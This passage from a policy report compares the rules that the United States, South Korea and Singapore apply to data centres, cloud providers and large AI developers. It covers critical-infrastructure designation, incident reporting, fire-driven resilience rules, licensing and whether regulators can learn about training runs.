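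The strikes show that armed forces now regard data centres as targets. They are weaker evidence on whether the United States needs another domestic sector, since the Amazon sites were in the Gulf. An American designation would not have given those sites air defences, and the American Security Project notes that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned AI infrastructure abroad.

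The think tank considers attacks inside the United States more likely to come from people already in the country than from foreign states. It reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against generators and other equipment outside data centres. It also says that companies rarely report physical intrusions because no rule requires them to, so the government cannot judge how common intrusions are. Requiring companies to report them would address this more directly than placing the companies in a critical infrastructure sector.

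### Which agency would be in charge

Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA is the best choice to lead an AI sector. The agency already runs eight sectors, its legal mission is to protect infrastructure, and it is used to problems that cross industries. She argued that finance, energy and government services will all depend on AI, so the lead agency must be able to coordinate across every department.

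Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, expects federal agencies to fight over which of them would take the lead. The Commerce and Treasury departments have had larger roles in AI policy under the Trump administration, and every agency has to agree on the leader before a designation can go through. Hayden compared the situation to the failed effort to make space a critical infrastructure sector, and noted that the cloud computing industry had also sought designation. He still believes the government will one day treat at least frontier models as critical infrastructure, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology.

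Bob Kolasky, who used to head CISA's National Risk Management Center, likewise expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and data-centre operators, to receive the designation eventually. But he told CyberScoop that the present 16 sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning", so telling a new one to work like the others would give it little guidance. AI companies could get useful warnings about an attack in a well-organised sector with an expert agency, but in a poorly organised one they might just attend a few meetings a year.

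CISA's leadership has shown little interest in a new sector. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, regards AI as a product of infrastructure, not infrastructure itself, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. But he said the things AI depends on, including data centres, are "probably critical". Andersen wants the agency to focus on the particular systems whose loss would do the most damage instead of on broad sectors. Under that approach, officials might single out a few very large AI sites for help without designating the industry. In March 2026 he also said that working relationships should matter more than formal assignments in deciding which agency takes the lead, according to CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*.

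### ANCHOR-CI and the White House task force

The government has rebuilt the committees through which it talks to infrastructure companies. For almost two decades, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council let officials and companies discuss sensitive weaknesses in private. The Trump administration abolished it in March 2025 with little explanation, and some industries stopped discussing certain matters with the government. At the end of June 2026, the government announced a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

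The government could bring AI developers and specialist compute providers into regular contact with CISA without a presidential designation, which would deliver much of the coordination that supporters of a new sector want. CISA manages ANCHOR-CI, approves its proposed members and can appoint others. According to Smart Cities Dive, ANCHOR-CI has four types of council: sector councils, regional councils, cross-sector councils that deal with the ways sectors depend on one another, and industry councils for industries that span several sectors. The American Security Project describes data centres as such an industry. Hayden said that CISA's director can also add individual companies to existing sectors.

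The councils give advice but can't order a company to improve its security or explain what a customer is doing. Companies may also say less than they did before 2025, because ANCHOR-CI lacks the old system's liability protections. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's information-sharing centre, said industry leaders had relied on those protections to speak candidly about weaknesses. The arrangement runs for two years, and the department can renew it any number of times.

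On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a White House task force on the security risks of AI, the "Super Intelligence Force". *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that its job includes coordinating the government's dealings with critical infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups. This overlaps with CISA's role, but CISA was absent from the announcement. A month later it was still missing from public discussion of the task force, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). Experts warned that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA, which knows them.

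CISA has also been short of staff. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the agency had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and that it did not get early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, when other agencies did. By September it was preparing to hire about 250 people (Geller, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, 2026). With these gaps, CISA would find it hard to take on a new sector whose technology changes every few months.

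In its main decisions on the subject since September, the administration created the task force and moved a long-delayed incident-reporting rule towards publication. Neither decision makes AI or data centres a seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. The frontier AI bills in Congress would regulate developers without relying on critical infrastructure designation.

### Incident reporting under CIRCIA

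The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022, would give sector membership a legal consequence it now lacks. It requires "covered entities" to report serious cyber incidents to CISA but leaves the agency to define most of the terms by regulation. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024.

Under the proposal, a company is covered if it belongs to any of the 16 sectors and is too big to count as a small business under federal rules. A small company is covered too if it meets a special criterion for its sector. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, list four kinds of reportable incident:

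- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- a significant disruption of operations
- a significant compromise that comes through a third party, such as a cloud provider

A covered company must report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that such an incident has occurred. If it pays a ransom, it must report the payment within 24 hours. The first report can be incomplete, since companies can send further information as they learn more. A company that must report to another federal agency may be able to skip the CISA report if the other report is substantially similar in content and timing and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. The proposal did not identify any existing reporting duty that would qualify.

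Suppose intruders break into a cloud company's storage and copy files belonging to a hospital group, a bank and an AI developer. The cloud company would have to report the breach of its own systems. Each customer that is a covered entity would probably have to report too, because someone gained access to its data through a compromised supplier. CISA could receive many reports about one break-in, although together they would show how far the damage had spread. Each customer's 72 hours would start when it reasonably believed an incident had occurred, so a customer that hears nothing from the provider might not report for weeks. Fein and colleagues advise companies to require prompt notification in their contracts with suppliers.

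This rule could reach further than NIS2 for AI developers. A large developer would be covered if it counts as part of the information technology sector, which seems likely for a company that sells software services. It would then have to report the theft of its model weights, whether from a rented cluster or its own data centre. Fein and colleagues explain that an incident at a covered company counts even when the affected systems are not themselves critical infrastructure. It is uncertain whether the final rule will apply to sites outside the United States, which matters for developers that train abroad.

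A new AI sector would therefore add less to CIRCIA than Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests when it presents incident reporting as a consequence of designation. The large cloud companies already belong to a sector, so designation would mainly remove doubt about companies whose sector is unclear, such as specialist data-centre operators.

This could change if CISA drops the size criterion, which many participants in its consultations asked it to do. Coverage would then depend on the criteria for each sector. One proposed criterion for information technology is supplying IT products or services to the federal government. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle would still be covered, but a company that rents AI chips only to private developers might not be.

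In *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Rulemaking; Town Hall Meetings* (2026), a notice from February, CISA asked whether it should write specific criteria for managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT systems, and for cloud providers "utilizing open-source software". The question is mostly about flaws in open-source code, but almost every cloud company uses such code, so a criterion of this kind could cover nearly the whole industry. CISA did not ask about AI chips, the size of a provider's clusters or what customers do with them.

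The reports would have limited value for controlling AI training because they would describe attacks, not what developers train. The act also restricts regulators from using a report's contents in enforcement against the company that filed it. That protection encourages companies to be frank about security failures, but a report that happened to reveal a worrying training run would therefore be a poor basis for legal action.

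### The unfinished rule

CISA had not published a final rule by 10 November 2026. It missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 after companies objected to the proposal. According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, they complained that the rule would cover too many companies, flood CISA with minor incidents, duplicate other reporting duties and collect sensitive information from victims. CISA planned public meetings for spring 2026 to hear suggestions, but the Department of Homeland Security went without funding from 14 February to 30 April. The meetings took place in June, on the revised schedule in the Federal Register's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2026).

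CISA sent its final version to the White House on 1 October for a review that can take up to 90 days, until 30 December. The text is not public, and it is unclear how much CISA changed, according to Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in late September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. His comment suggests less duplication for companies, but it does not show whether the size criterion survived or whether cloud providers have their own criteria.

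Only federal civilian agencies must currently report incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). If an intruder steals a developer's model weights from a cloud company, the company can report the theft voluntarily, and federal law can protect what it submits from disclosure. A publicly traded company must disclose the theft under securities rules if it is important to investors, but cloud companies have no duty under CIRCIA to tell CISA until the final rule takes effect.

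## What does South Korea require of data centres and AI developers?

Designation as critical infrastructure brings legal duties in South Korea, unlike membership of a critical infrastructure sector in the United States. A separate law, in force since January 2026, puts safety duties on companies whose AI systems took more than a set amount of computing to train. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which oversees telecommunications and research, has a leading role under both laws. South Korea also has disaster rules for data centres, most of them introduced after two fires.

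### How a ministry designates a facility

South Korea's Act on the Protection of Information and Communications Infrastructure dates from 2001 (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2024). It covers only electronic attacks, so even a destructive fire is not an incident under the act. The Korean text, *정보통신기반 보호법* (Ministry of Government Legislation [법제처], 2020), lists hacking, viruses, denial-of-service attacks, electromagnetic pulses and the planting of hidden access routes.

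The head of each central government ministry or agency can designate facilities in its own field. The ministry must consider how important the operator's work is to the country, how much that work depends on the facility, and how closely the facility is connected to others. It must also consider how much damage an attack could do, and how likely an attack is or how easy recovery would be. It can demand documents from the operator to help it decide.

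A committee under the prime minister reviews every designation and may hear from the operator first. The science ministry and the National Intelligence Service (NIS) can recommend a facility for designation, and the responsible ministry must then ask the committee to consider whether to designate it. Ministries normally publish their designations but can keep them secret for national security, so outsiders can't be sure which compute providers the act covers.

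Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that ministries designate facilities one by one. A large cloud company therefore doesn't come under the act automatically, whereas it would under NIS2. One designated system is dBrain, which handles the government's budget and accounts. A cloud site that serves banks would also be a good candidate. A site that only trains AI models would again be a weak candidate, unless a ministry decided that AI development was work of national importance. That is conceivable, because the government wants South Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers.

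### Assessments, plans and incident notices

The operator of a designated facility must assess the facility's weaknesses at least once a year, according to Ko and colleagues. It can form its own team or use an approved outside body, such as a security company or the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA). The responsible ministry can order an extra assessment if a new kind of attack appears or the facility changes substantially. In December 2025 the science ministry added checks on cloud and web services to the assessment standard.

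The operator then draws up measures for prevention, backup and recovery and sends them to the responsible ministry. The ministry combines the measures from its field into a protection plan, which the committee normally reviews. The science ministry, the NIS and the defence ministry can check whether operators have carried out their measures. The NIS may not give technical support to facilities that store personal data, which would rule out most commercial clouds. This restriction is presumably meant to keep an intelligence service away from citizens' records.

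If the measures are inadequate, the responsible ministry can order more. An operator that disobeys can be fined up to 20 million won (roughly €12,000), far less than the European fines. As under NIS2, a ministry could not use this power to end a training run in a secure building, because it can only order measures that protect the facility.

The operator must notify the authorities or KISA when it learns that an attack has disrupted, paralysed or destroyed the facility. The act sets no deadline. An intruder who only copied a model's weights would arguably have done none of those things, so the operator might not have to notify anyone.

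The Network Act, South Korea's general law on online services, probably closes this gap. It requires service providers to report an incident to the science ministry or KISA within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Until recently the authorities investigated only after such a report, which critics said delayed the response and let the damage spread, according to BKL's *Amendment to the IT Network Act* (2026). An amendment in force since 1 October 2026 created a committee to consider whether the ministry should investigate a suspected incident, as the law firm Shin & Kim's *과기정통부, 침해사고 선제 대응을 위한 ‘침해사고 조사심의위원회’ 사전 가동* (2026) describes. A cloud company that did not report stolen weights could now be investigated if the ministry had another reason to suspect a theft.

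### The Pangyo fire of 2022

In October 2022 a fire broke out at a data centre in Pangyo, south of Seoul, owned by the technology company SK C&C. The fire disrupted services at Kakao, which runs the country's dominant messaging app, for more than five days, according to Asia Business Daily's *Will Samsung Electronics and Kakao Be Designated as National Critical Infrastructure?* Naver, the largest Korean search engine, also had faults.

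Major telecommunications companies already had to prepare for such disasters, but SK C&C's data-centre business, Kakao and Naver did not. On 8 December 2022 the National Assembly amended three laws to include them. Shin & Kim's *부가통신서비스의 안정성 확보 의무를 강화하는 내용으로 정보통신 관련 3법이 개정되었습니다* (2022) sets out the main changes:

| Law | Companies | New duties |
|---|---|---|
| Framework Act on Broadcasting Communications Development | Large data-centre operators and large online services | Submit a disaster plan every year, with servers, storage, networks and power supplies spread out and duplicated |
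| Telecommunications Business Act | Large online services | Report every January on how they keep the service stable; supply user and traffic figures on request |
| Network Act | Data-centre operators, companies that run data centres for their own online services, and some tenants | Take protective measures, accept checks and report long outages |

The National Assembly left the size thresholds to presidential decree, but specified that they should be based on criteria such as user numbers or traffic for online services, and facility size and operator revenue for data centres. A large training cluster could meet such a threshold because of its size, whatever it was computing.

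Unlike NIS2, the Network Act now covers companies that run data centres to provide their own online services. An AI developer that served a chatbot from its own data centre would be covered. If it used the data centre only to train models, it could argue that it wasn't providing a service from there.

A cloud company that leases a hall from a colocation operator must, like every tenant, cooperate with the operator's protective measures. A tenant that has exclusive control of its space, for instance because it installs its own protective equipment or decides who may enter, must also take measures itself and report outages. These duties can therefore fall on the company that runs the machines. An outage report covers the state of the service, the cause, the emergency response and the recovery plan, but need not include what customers were doing.

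The science ministry enforces these rules through inspections. In the 2025 round, inspectors checked data centres on 164 points, including power supply and readiness for lithium battery fires, Digital Today reported. They found 8 faults, down from 35 the year before. They also checked online services on 48 points, such as backups and whether software updates are tested before release.

### The Daejeon fire of 2025

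The reforms after the Pangyo fire raised safety standards for private data centres but not for the government's own. The National Information Resources Service runs the data centres that house many government systems. Its Daejeon centre opened in 2005 with a separate battery room in the basement, but after 2012 staff placed batteries in the server rooms. The service recognised the danger after the fire, and in 2024 it began separating the batteries from the servers.

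On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were moving batteries from a fifth-floor server room to the basement. The fire burned out the room, and all 709 government systems in the building went down. Full recovery took 95 days, according to the national AI strategy council's review, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026). Engineers restored 693 systems in Daejeon by mid-November and moved the other 16 to a centre in Daegu. The cabinet approved about 178 billion won in reserve funds for the recovery.

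The outage lasted so long mainly because the systems lacked working copies elsewhere. None of the service's systems ran in two centres at once, which would have let one centre take over immediately if the other failed. One agency housed in the centre had asked for a disaster recovery system in March 2024, but the service told it to wait until there was a policy on the most important systems.

The government tightened the battery standards for public data centres on 11 February 2026, through a notice under the E-Government Act. Operators must now space batteries apart, put fire-resistant walls between them and other equipment, keep power cables out of battery rooms and track the batteries' age. Agencies with disaster recovery systems must also hold realistic drills at least once a year. The council's plan proposes recovery within one hour for the most important systems, such as the resident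 register, and within 3 to 12 hours for other essential public services. The government intends to close the Daejeon centre by 2030.

These changes bind public bodies, but they will also affect commercial compute providers. The government plans to keep classified data in state-controlled centres and move less sensitive data to private clouds. More public services will then depend on commercial providers, which strengthens the case for designating their facilities.

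The Daejeon centre, unlike the Pangyo data centre, was already designated as national critical infrastructure when it burned. The designation comes from a different law, the Framework Act on the Management of Disasters and Safety, which covers 368 facilities in 11 sectors. Designation brings protection plans, backup networks and safety checks, but in Daejeon these did not stop a single battery from disabling every system in the building.

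In May 2026 the interior ministry began reviewing that system, according to Asia Business Daily. The ministry is considering a new sector for industries whose failure would badly affect other sectors or whose products are hard to replace. Kakao, chip makers and AI companies could eventually fall under this sector. For now the ministry is discussing types of industry and has not proposed designating particular companies.

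### Safety duties for large AI systems

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its purposes are to protect people's rights and dignity and to make the country more competitive, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Officials called its safety duties for the most advanced AI a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), although the EU's AI Act also has a compute threshold for developers.

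The Korean threshold is 10²⁶ cumulative training operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A cluster of 50,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach it in about 58 days. A system must also meet other requirements before the duty applies, according to Digital Today.

Companies responsible for such systems must manage risks and protect users throughout each system's life, and report to the science ministry on how they do so. These duties fall on "AI business operators" whose own system exceeds the threshold, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). A cloud company that trains its own large model could be covered. If it only rents chips to a developer, the duties fall on the developer, whose system it is.

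The act has separate rules for "high-impact" AI, which it defines by use. The uses include critical infrastructure such as energy supply, drinking water, health care and nuclear facilities. These rules apply to AI that helps to run a power station or waterworks, but not to the computers on which a developer trained it. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can fall under both sets of rules.

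The science ministry can issue suspension and corrective orders under the act, and a company that ignores them can be fined. According to the US International Trade Administration, the ministry announced a grace period of at least one year from the start of 2026, during which it will generally put off investigations and fines. The exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* describes the grace period as lasting several years and quotes documents in which the ministry promises an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Either way, a developer that failed to report a large training run in 2026 would probably face no penalty unless the model did serious harm.

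### The AI data centre act of 2026

The AI Basic Act covers data centres and the safety duty in separate chapters. Article 25, on government policy for AI data centres, is in the chapter on developing the industry, according to the contents list in Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). The safety duty is in Article 32, in the chapter on ethics and trustworthiness.

Critics soon said that Article 25 was too weak and that the act gave the government little legal authority to support the infrastructure the industry needed, according to KIPEC's *Legislative Updates from The National Assembly of Korea* (2026). On 7 May 2026 the National Assembly passed a special act to speed up construction. It will take effect on 10 March 2027.

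The special act lets a company apply to the science ministry for all its permits at once. If the responsible agency doesn't refuse a permit within the legal review period, the company receives it automatically. For example, the period is 150 days for the power grid impact assessment, which sites outside the Seoul region don't need. Operators will also be able to buy renewable electricity directly from producers. Bizhankook reported that critics called the law "promotion-only" because it lacked even minimal environmental rules.

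A decree will determine which sites count as AI data centres. In September the science ministry planned to use electrical power as the test, according to *AI 데이터센터 특별법 하위법령 윤곽…시설 인정 기준은 '전력'* (한, 2026). *정부는 AIDC 규제 완화 추진하는데…국회선 인허가 강화 움직임* (한, 2026) reported that by November the government was relaxing the criteria so that more sites could qualify. Companies have a reason to seek the label under this act because it brings faster permits, but they would have a reason to avoid it under an act that imposed burdens on AI data centres.

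Some lawmakers already want stricter rules, though the act has not yet taken effect. A bill from Chae Hyun-il and others would require a local government's permission for large new AI data centres and major extensions, according to *AIDC 특별법 시행 넉 달 전인데 '지자체장 허가' 개정안 추진?* (최, 2026). Officials would have to consult residents and consider disaster management and the effect on homes and schools. Chae's office pointed to a part of Seoul where there are four data centres and nine more are expected. The bill concerns a data centre's effects on its neighbours, so a local government would have no reason to ask which models the site would train.

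### What the ministry learns about a customer's training run

No Korean rule appears to require a data-centre operator to report a customer's training run. If a developer rents a cluster in South Korea and trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the developer must report to the science ministry, provided the AI Basic Act applies. The operator must report to the same ministry if a fire or an attack interrupts its service. If the service is not interrupted and the developer does not report, the ministry receives no report from either company.

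The ministry could not easily use its other powers to find out. Under the Network Act it can demand material from data-centre operators, but only to establish whether a company is covered and whether it has taken the required protective measures. Digital Today reported that 693 companies, including data-centre operators and infrastructure-as-a-service companies, must disclose their security spending and staff for 2026. Those figures don't identify a provider's customers, though they might help a developer choose a well-protected provider.

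The special act may produce more useful information, because it requires the science ministry to survey AI data centres regularly and publish the results. The surveys could show how much capacity the country has and where. But Shin & Kim's summary mentions no duty to name customers or describe their work. The surveys are meant to help the industry grow, and companies would probably object to answering questions about their customers for a published survey.

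## What does Singapore require of major cloud and data-centre operators?

Singapore will require its largest cloud and data-centre providers to hold a licence, whereas NIS2 only requires such companies to register with the authorities. The Digital Infrastructure Act, which parliament passed on 7 October 2026, creates the licences. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media, will issue them and will be able to attach conditions to them, suspend them or revoke them. The Cybersecurity Act 2018, which the Commissioner of Cybersecurity enforces, protects important computer systems from attack. Both laws contain duties for major compute providers, but neither set appears to have taken effect yet.

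### The Cybersecurity Act

The Cybersecurity Act originally covered critical information infrastructure, meaning the computer systems that essential services such as utilities depend on. Parliament widened the Act on 7 May 2024. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, several of the changes took effect on 31 October 2025. The commissioner can now designate virtual computers and systems located entirely abroad. Owners of designated systems must also report incidents in connected systems that their suppliers control.

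Another change concerns essential services that run on another company's computers. If a hospital group keeps its patient records in a commercial cloud, the commissioner can make the group responsible for the cybersecurity of that system. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the group must then obtain legally binding commitments from the cloud company to supply information about the system's design and operation, meet security standards and give notice of major changes. These commitments cover only the system that the essential service uses, so they do not necessarily improve the security of a cluster that the same company rents to an AI developer.

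The commissioner can also designate a "system of temporary cybersecurity concern" for up to a year at a time. The system must be at high risk of a cyberattack, and its loss or compromise must threaten serious harm to national security, the economy, public safety or a similar interest. The government's examples are systems that support elections or vaccine distribution. A training cluster in Singapore could arguably qualify if officials believed a foreign state was about to steal a very capable model. The owner would have to explain how the system worked, report incidents and follow written directions on security. These duties would help protect the training run but not control what it produced.

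The part of the amendment aimed at compute providers did not take effect with the rest. It will require providers of "major foundational digital infrastructure", a new class that covers cloud computing and data-centre services, to follow codes of practice and standards of performance and to report cyber incidents. DLA Piper described this part as still pending in late 2025. It had probably not taken effect by October 2026 either, because *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m* (Lee, 2026) describes its reporting duties in the future tense.

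### Three outages and a second law

A cybersecurity law does little about outages caused by cooling failures or fires. *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), a statement by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), describes three incidents that exposed this gap. In February 2023, a power surge tripped the cooling at a data centre and caused a cloud outage of several hours that affected the government and other organisations. In October 2023, another cooling failure disrupted online banking and payments at major banks for more than 12 hours. Customers made over 810,000 failed attempts to reach the services, and 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions failed. In September 2024, a fire at a data centre affected cloud services used by online shops and other platforms.

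None of these was a cyberattack. IMDA published voluntary resilience guidelines in February 2025. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state who presented the new bill, told parliament that voluntary measures had raised standards but could not ensure consistent results across the industry, according to AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026). Licensing would let IMDA decide which companies may operate, set a common minimum standard and raise it over time.

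The ministry consulted on a draft in July 2026 and introduced the bill on 8 September. As introduced, the *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2026) creates two licences. The first is the "major FDI licence", where FDI stands for foundational digital infrastructure.

| | Foundational licence | Data-centre licence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Security and continuity of service | Energy and water efficiency |
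| Data centres | Critical IT load of at least 10 MW | Critical IT load of at least 3 MW |
| Cloud providers | Average annual revenue of at least S$100 million from users in Singapore over three years | No separate test |
| Own-use data centres | Not covered | Covered |
| Maximum fine for breach of duties | S$1 million or 10% of annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher | The same |

The act takes effect on a date the minister sets by notice in the government gazette. Existing operators will then have six months to apply for a licence and may keep operating while IMDA considers their applications. A company that operates without a licence after that commits an offence and can be fined up to S$100,000.

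### Who needs a foundational licence

About two-thirds of Singapore's roughly 70 data centres will need the foundational licence. The authorities did not name the companies, but Lee mentions Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as firms of the right size. Together the data centres have a capacity of more than 1.6 gigawatts, an average of about 23 megawatts each. That total is less than OpenAI's computing fleet drew at the end of 2025, and a site at the 10-megawatt threshold is far smaller than the clusters used for frontier training.

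The data-centre test covers colocation operators and cloud companies that run their own buildings. According to MDDI, it excludes sites used "solely" for internal purposes, so an AI developer that trained models in its own data centre would not need a foundational licence. A cloud company that served customers and trained its own models in the same building probably would need one.

For cloud companies, the test counts revenue from infrastructure as a service and from platforms on which customers run their own applications, but not from finished software. Because it uses a three-year average, it can miss a fast-growing company. A chip-rental firm whose Singapore revenue went from S$20 million to S$80 million and then S$170 million would average S$90 million and would not need a licence for its cloud service. The test also excludes revenue from business customers that are neither incorporated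 nor registered in Singapore, so a company could rent a very large cluster there to foreign developers and stay below the threshold.

To be covered by the bill, a service must meet one of these thresholds, and its failure must also be likely to disrupt "a large number of businesses or organisations". The ministry regards the thresholds as a way of identifying such services, so it may treat every commercial site above 10 megawatts as covered. But an operator that rented a whole building to one developer for training could argue that a breakdown would disrupt only that developer.

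### Security, continuity and incident notices

A company with a foundational licence will have to protect its service against physical and cyber threats, make unexpected interruptions less likely, have plans to restore the service quickly, and notify IMDA of certain incidents. The act leaves almost all the detail to regulations and codes of practice, which officials were still working out in October. They have yet to decide, for example, how long an outage must last before the company has to report it, or how soon it must do so.

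MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), the ministry's reply to 25 consultation responses, gives some idea of what the rules will contain. Companies pointed out that a cloud company's own data centre works differently from a colocation site. The ministry changed the definition of a data-centre service to reflect this and plans separate codes of practice for the two types of site. It also agreed that a colocation operator should not be responsible for customer-owned equipment outside its control.

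That last decision could leave a gap in the security duties covering rented AI chips. Suppose a cloud company below the revenue threshold puts 50,000 chips in a leased hall. The colocation operator needs a licence and must protect the building, the power supply and the cooling. The cloud company controls the chips and the software running on them, but it needs no licence for its cloud service. If an intruder stole a model over the network, the company best placed to prevent the theft would have had no security duty under the act.

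A large cloud company will have duties under both laws once they are in force. If both laws require it to report an attack in similar terms, it will report only to IMDA, which will pass the relevant information to the Cyber Security Agency. If the codes of practice conflict, the one under the Cybersecurity Act prevails. Tan said operators might later have to notify their users of disruptions as well.

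### Fines, suspensions and emergency orders

For a company whose turnover in Singapore exceeds S$10 million, the maximum fine is 10% of that turnover. This percentage is five times the minimum that NIS2 sets for essential entities, but NIS2 counts worldwide turnover, so a global cloud company could face a larger fine in Europe.

IMDA can also issue written directions, for instance to order an audit or require a company to follow a code of practice. The fine for ignoring a direction is at most S$100,000, which is small for a large cloud company, so the threat to its licence matters more. IMDA can revoke a licence or suspend it for up to a year if the company commits a sufficiently serious breach, or if it is "undesirable in the public interest" for the company to keep providing the service.

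In principle, IMDA could use the public-interest ground, which does not require a security failure, against a provider that kept supplying a customer whose work the government considered dangerous. Suspension would be a crude way to stop a training run, because it would also cut off the hospitals and banks that used the same service. It would also be slow, because IMDA must give the company a chance to respond and the order can't take effect until at least 14 days after IMDA serves it.

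In an emergency the minister can act faster under section 18, which allows orders to any person or organisation to take measures against a serious and imminent threat to national security, public safety or several other interests. The minister can demand real-time information from a provider's computers, and anyone who disobeys without a reasonable excuse faces up to 10 years in prison. But the danger must come from a threat to the "continuous provision" of a major service. The minister could therefore order a customer to stop software that was about to bring down a cloud service. As with the powers under NIS2, the minister could not halt a training run that left the service working normally.

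### The licence for data centres above 3 megawatts

The data-centre licence is mainly an environmental measure, but the government will learn more about computing capacity from it than from the foundational licence, because the data-centre licence also covers sites that operators run for their own use. The exceptions are government and public-authority sites, university and polytechnic sites dedicated to research, and sites that telecommunications, electricity or gas companies use for their licensed business.

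Each licence will state the critical IT load at which the site may operate. The operator must tell IMDA within seven days of learning that someone has gained or given up a stake of 5% or more. An AI developer with its own 30-megawatt training site would have to disclose who controlled the site and how much power its computers could use. But the licence does not require the operator to report what the computers are doing.

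If an operator breaks the rules, IMDA can reduce its permitted critical IT load. This power comes closer to a limit on computing than any in the European, American or Korean infrastructure laws described so far. Parliament created it as a penalty in a law about energy and water, so using it to slow AI training would invite a legal challenge. It would also be imprecise, since an operator told to cut its load by a third could switch off other work and continue the training run.

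The first requirements will concern power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity use of its computing equipment. A perfect score is 1. A site with 10 megawatts of computing equipment would draw 13 megawatts at the ratio of 1.3 that the government required in its July 2023 allocation of capacity, and 12.5 megawatts at the 1.25 required in August 2026.

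The act also allows IMDA to set efficiency standards for the servers inside a data centre, including customers' servers. Operators objected that they often don't own or manage that equipment and know little about customers' plans to replace it. The ministry agreed not to impose such standards at first and encouraged operators to ask their customers. Colocation operators would have the same difficulty with any rule requiring them to know what a customer's chips were computing.

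### The objections in parliament

Nineteen MPs debated the bill for five hours over two days, and all MPs supported it. Sharael Taha and Saktiandi Supaat asked whether the new requirements would make Singapore less competitive and drive investment to its neighbours. Tan replied that clear rules give businesses certainty, and that the government could adjust the detailed requirements as circumstances changed. This is a reasonable answer for companies planning to stay for decades, but they can't judge the cost until the codes of practice exist.

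Neo Kok Beng and Shawn Loh asked whether the government would help older data centres upgrade. Tan accepted that the efficiency rules would be harder for these centres to meet and promised to work with operators that needed more time. Edward Chia and Nadia Samdin worried that households might subsidise data centres' electricity. Tan answered that data centres pay commercial rates or buy on the wholesale market, not at the regulated household tariff. Tan's answer covers how data centres are billed, but not whether their demand could raise the wholesale price.

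In CNA's video report from the debate, *He Ting Ru on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), the MP He Ting Ru asks whether the race to build data centres for AI compromises the country's climate targets. On sustainability, the minister conceded that efficiency was only a starting point, because an efficient data centre can still use a great deal of electricity and water. Another MP, Dennis Tan, questioned the law's exemptions for government agencies, according to CNA's *Dennis Tan on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026).

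### How promises become licence conditions

Singapore has little land, power and water to spare, so the government allocates new data-centre capacity in rounds. In August 2026 it awarded 200 megawatts to four operators. Applicants compete partly by promising benefits to the country, such as investment, jobs, research or new sources of clean energy. The act lets IMDA write these promises into the licence and enforce them.

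IMDA invites applications and considers each company's experience, the efficiency of its proposed site and its value to the economy. It must consider the opinion of the Economic Development Board, the agency that attracts investment, on economic value. A company might promise to open a research laboratory and to pay for a solar project that would supply its data centre by 2030. If it wins, both promises can become conditions of its licence. If it never opens the laboratory, IMDA must again consider the board's opinion and can then fine the company, shorten its licence, reduce its permitted critical IT load or, in a serious case, revoke the licence.

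If an operator saves money by breaking a limit on a particular energy source, such as gas, IMDA can take back the savings, besides making the operator hand over carbon credits for the extra emissions. For example, if electricity within the limit would have cost S$30 million, and the operator paid S$26 million for electricity and S$1 million for carbon credits, IMDA can demand up to S$3 million.

For both licences, IMDA may impose "any conditions" it decides on, whether for all licence holders, a group or a single company. On the face of it, these could include a duty to identify customers. IMDA can also change the conditions of an existing licence, normally after giving the company at least 28 days to comment. It must consider the public interest each time, and a company can ask it to reconsider and then appeal to the minister. A court might reject a condition unrelated to the purposes of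 the act.

A new licence condition would also widen what IMDA could find out. Its officers can demand any document they reasonably need to check whether a company is complying with its licence, even if the company's contract with a customer requires secrecy. Today they would have no reason to ask which models a customer was training, but they would need that information to check compliance with a condition on large training runs.

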